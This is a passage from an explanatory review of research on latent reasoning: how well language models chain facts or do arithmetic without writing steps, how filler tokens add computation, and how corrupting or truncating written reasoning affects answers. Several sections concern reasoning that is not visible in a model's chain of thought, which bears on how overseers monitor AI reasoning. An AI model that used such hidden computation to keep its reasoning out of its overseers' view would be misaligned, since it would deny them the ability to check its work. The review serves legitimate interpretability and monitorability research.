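The proof uses a simplified transformer. The researchers decided in advance which layer handles which level of the tree, restricted which positions attention could use, and rounded the attention parameters after every update. GPT-2 learned to multiply without these aids, so its layers may have divided the work differently. The method also needs one layer for each level of the tree. Four layers can handle 16 secret bits without written steps, but for 32 bits the network would need to add a fifth layer, use a different method, or write out one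 level of the tree.

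## How much current models work out without writing anything down

With the right training, a small network can learn to carry out steps in its layers that it would otherwise write down. Researchers test how much large general-purpose models can do without such training by making them answer questions immediately.

### Removing the shortcuts

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and it answers "the United States". It may have found the year, 1984, and then the host. But it could also get the answer right without finding the year, because Johansson is American and many texts mention her together with her country.

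Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions like this. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training sets, and kept a question only if no document mentioned both its starting point (here, Johansson) and its answer. Like Biran and colleagues, they also dropped questions that a model still got right without the name. They then tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions and measured

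share combined = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows

The table gives the results for the two best models, by type of bridge entity.

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall figures are low mainly because 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge, while only 166 have a country, so the average is a poor measure of two-hop reasoning in general. But the precautions made a large difference, since the models' average was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without them.

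GPT-4o combined 92.8% of the facts it knew when it could write out the steps, so confusion about the question rarely caused its failures. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training texts often mention several facts about a country together. In one small model, Mistral 7B, they could read the bridge entity from the hidden states more often when that entity was a country than when it was a year.

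### Two, three and four hops

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested newer models on longer chains of real facts. The models had to reply with only the answer. In one three-hop question, they had to name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

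| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

"Filler" here means the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right.

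Greenblatt chose types of question with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and applied the same limit to the intermediate values. The facts in a chain are also unrelated, so a text about Pushkin's death is unlikely to mention goldenrod. Greenblatt excluded phrases such as "the 17th US president" because texts introduce Andrew Johnson this way so often that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question. Gaps in knowledge can't explain many failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

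The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain, because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's answer, limited the reply to 20 tokens, and marked a reply as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini might still have written reasoning that the service relaying its replies left out. Greenblatt estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that this greatly inflated the results. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against such hidden reasoning, since written reasoning makes those questions easy.

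The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out steps. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

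His harder question was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. This takes one more step, because the model has to add 76 and 6 and then find element 82, which is lead. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

Greenblatt found the same difference on larger sets of similar questions. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the answer was the sum of two numbers it had to recall, but 7.3% when it also had to turn the sum into the name of an element. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89.0% and 36.0%. A model can look up two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Sums of more than two numbers were also easier than chains of the same length, though by less than Greenblatt had expected.

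### Why counting to 300 can help

Filler tokens, such as numbers in order, a row of dots or meaningless text, contain no information about the question. Models from 2023 couldn't use them. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common benchmarks.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that later models can answer more accurately without written steps when the prompt includes filler text or repeats the problem. On 907 fairly easy competition maths problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy without written steps rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots raised it to 50%, and dummy Latin text to 51%. Stating the problem five times instead of once also gave 51%. Accuracy hardly changed when Greenblatt deleted the sentence telling the model that the numbers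 gave it extra space to process the problem, which suggests that the gain didn't come from the model reading that sentence as a hint to try harder.

Filler can also lower accuracy. On arithmetic expressions such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − …), counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%.

A model runs every filler token through all its layers, so 300 extra tokens give it 300 extra positions at which to compute. But because the filler is the same for every question, the model can't use it to pass a result from the top layer back to the bottom, as it can by writing "37" for Pushkin's age.

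*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) concludes that pause tokens widen the computation but don't let it take more serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that shallow circuits can handle. Unlike filler, repeating the layers adds depth. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that what a padded transformer can compute depends mainly on its depth and numerical precision, and hardly on other details such as the width of its hidden states.

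Filler still helps with chains of two or three facts, probably because the model has enough layers for a short chain but often fails to find a fact early enough to use it, and more positions give it more chances to do so.

### What happens at the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the hidden states at filler tokens in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On short chains of equations, each of which used the result of an earlier one, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to add two recalled facts, with DeepSeek V3 going from 21% to 24%. On several tasks, filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

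The researchers used the logit lens to compare three ways of solving the equations. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the position of the answer, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So the computation at the dots resembles an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, not a silent chain of thought.

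The logit lens also shows where the models go wrong when adding two facts. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, one fact was readable at the early dots, the other at later dots, and their sum just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both facts were usually still readable, but the sum was not.

To test whether the model uses these states, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They replaced the stored states at one question's filler tokens with those from the other. With 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. The states at the dots therefore affect the answer but seldom determine it alone, perhaps because the model can still read the original question directly.

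Better scores with filler don't always mean more reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models using counting from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows some of the results for expressions with five to seven operations and for multiplying two four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication, with filler |
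|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, because it could already do nearly all of these calculations without writing anything down. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are less reliable than the others, though. Outside researchers can't write the start of these models' answers, so selection effects may have influenced the results.

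In an experiment on Qwen3-235B, an open model, researchers stopped the filler tokens from using anything that came before them. The filler still improved accuracy in one multiplication test, although the model couldn't have been using those tokens to work on the question. The gain may have come from a change in how the model distributed its attention. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 are therefore better evidence of extra computation than higher accuracy is.

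### Questions that take a person three minutes

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put many kinds of question on one scale. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that cover maths, coding, knowledge and other areas. The models couldn't write any reasoning before they answered. The researchers estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, and fitted a curve to each model's results. With simplified symbols, it has the form

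chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

Here t is the human time, b sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer, and T is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, if T is 3 minutes and b is 1, the model correctly answers 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions.

GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If that continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure doubled every 437 days.

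The horizon for software tasks in which models can write out their reasoning has doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the horizon without written reasoning. The two trends were similar until GPT-4. Ward and colleagues say they diverged because most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

"Three minutes" describes how hard the questions are for people. The model may do less reasoning than a person would, because it may remember something the person would have to work out. The researchers accept that some of their benchmarks test recall, but they think the result still tracks reasoning well, if imperfectly, because many others depend heavily on reasoning.

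Readers of the study also questioned the mix of tasks. Only one benchmark in the main analysis had typical times of over half an hour, and it tests how well a model spots sabotage by another AI. Some models did well on questions that take under a minute or about an hour but badly on five-minute ones, a pattern that doesn't fit a smooth curve well. The researchers replied that leaving out any one benchmark didn't change their conclusions much, and that the trend was similar when they added longer tasks.

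Another weakness is that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated many of the human times. Using only questions with measured times gives a doubling time of 349 days, close to the main result, but the interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days. The evidence is strong that models can answer harder questions without writing anything down than they used to, but the rate of improvement and any forecast for 2030 are much less certain.

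### Seven sentences that defeat smaller models

In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu tested what may be the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years ("Ann was born in 1987"), then links three other people to them ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann"). The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models for this study, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of good web text. Some were transformers and others used designs without ordinary attention. When the prompt stated a person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model gave the right year at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop question, guessing among the three years gives 33.3%, and nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion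 parameters did better, at about 50%. A model would score 50% if it found the answer a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise, or if it could always rule out one of the three years. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the 8-billion-parameter transformers' advantage.

At first sight this contradicts Greenblatt's results, but the experiments differ in several ways.

Scale is one possible explanation, but a poor one by itself. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has a trillion, though each uses fewer than 40 billion for any one token. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn to answer the birth-year question. But when Yang and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same families, the larger ones were only slightly better at combining facts without writing out the steps.

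Training data probably matters more. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, transformers with under 100 million parameters learned to answer questions with several hops when their training data contained many such questions. Ordinary web text seems to contain too few, so Allen-Zhu recommends adding some early in training. The 64 models were also trained only to predict web text, while the commercial models that Greenblatt tested had further training.

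The small models hadn't learned to chain facts reliably even when they could read them in the prompt, so the source of the facts can't explain their failure. Attention can reach facts in the prompt from any layer, so the models didn't have to store anything twice. For a capable model, chaining facts from the prompt is much easier than chaining them from its parameters. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the prompt, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

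The prompts also differed, since Allen-Zhu's models got a short instruction but no worked examples. No single experiment has yet varied size, data and prompt separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Cutting and corrupting written steps

When a model does write out its steps, researchers can change a step to see whether the answer depends on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, then gave a wrong answer.

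| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Wrong after an error in one step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps seem to matter more on tasks that are harder for the model. But the kind of error also differed, with altered numbers or operations in the school maths questions and misleading sentences in the others. To separate the two effects, Jia and Mu tried each kind of error on the other kind of task. Misleading sentences led to wrong answers on 6.5% of attempts in school maths, while altered numbers did so on 64.5% of attempts in a harder arithmetic task. Task difficulty therefore mattered far more than the kind of error.

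Some of the misleading sentences state a wrong answer, and a model may copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of thought mostly follows any answer stated in the text, such as "the answer is 12", even if the steps before it lead to a different answer. If so, changing a middle step could have little effect even when the model originally needed that step to find the answer. But copying can't explain the result for altered numbers in the harder arithmetic task, because those errors don't state a final answer.

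The 3.9% also doesn't show that the model can do school maths without writing. After the altered step, it could still see the question and write as many more steps as it needed, so even a model that depends heavily on writing could recover by redoing the calculation. In the experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, solved most school maths questions with written steps but few without them.

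Cutting the chain short gives a more direct test of whether the remaining steps are necessary. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how probable each answer was after every written step in several reasoning models. The models often switched from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer within a single step, well before they stopped writing. Later steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping at this point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the models may well have needed the earlier steps to reach the answer.
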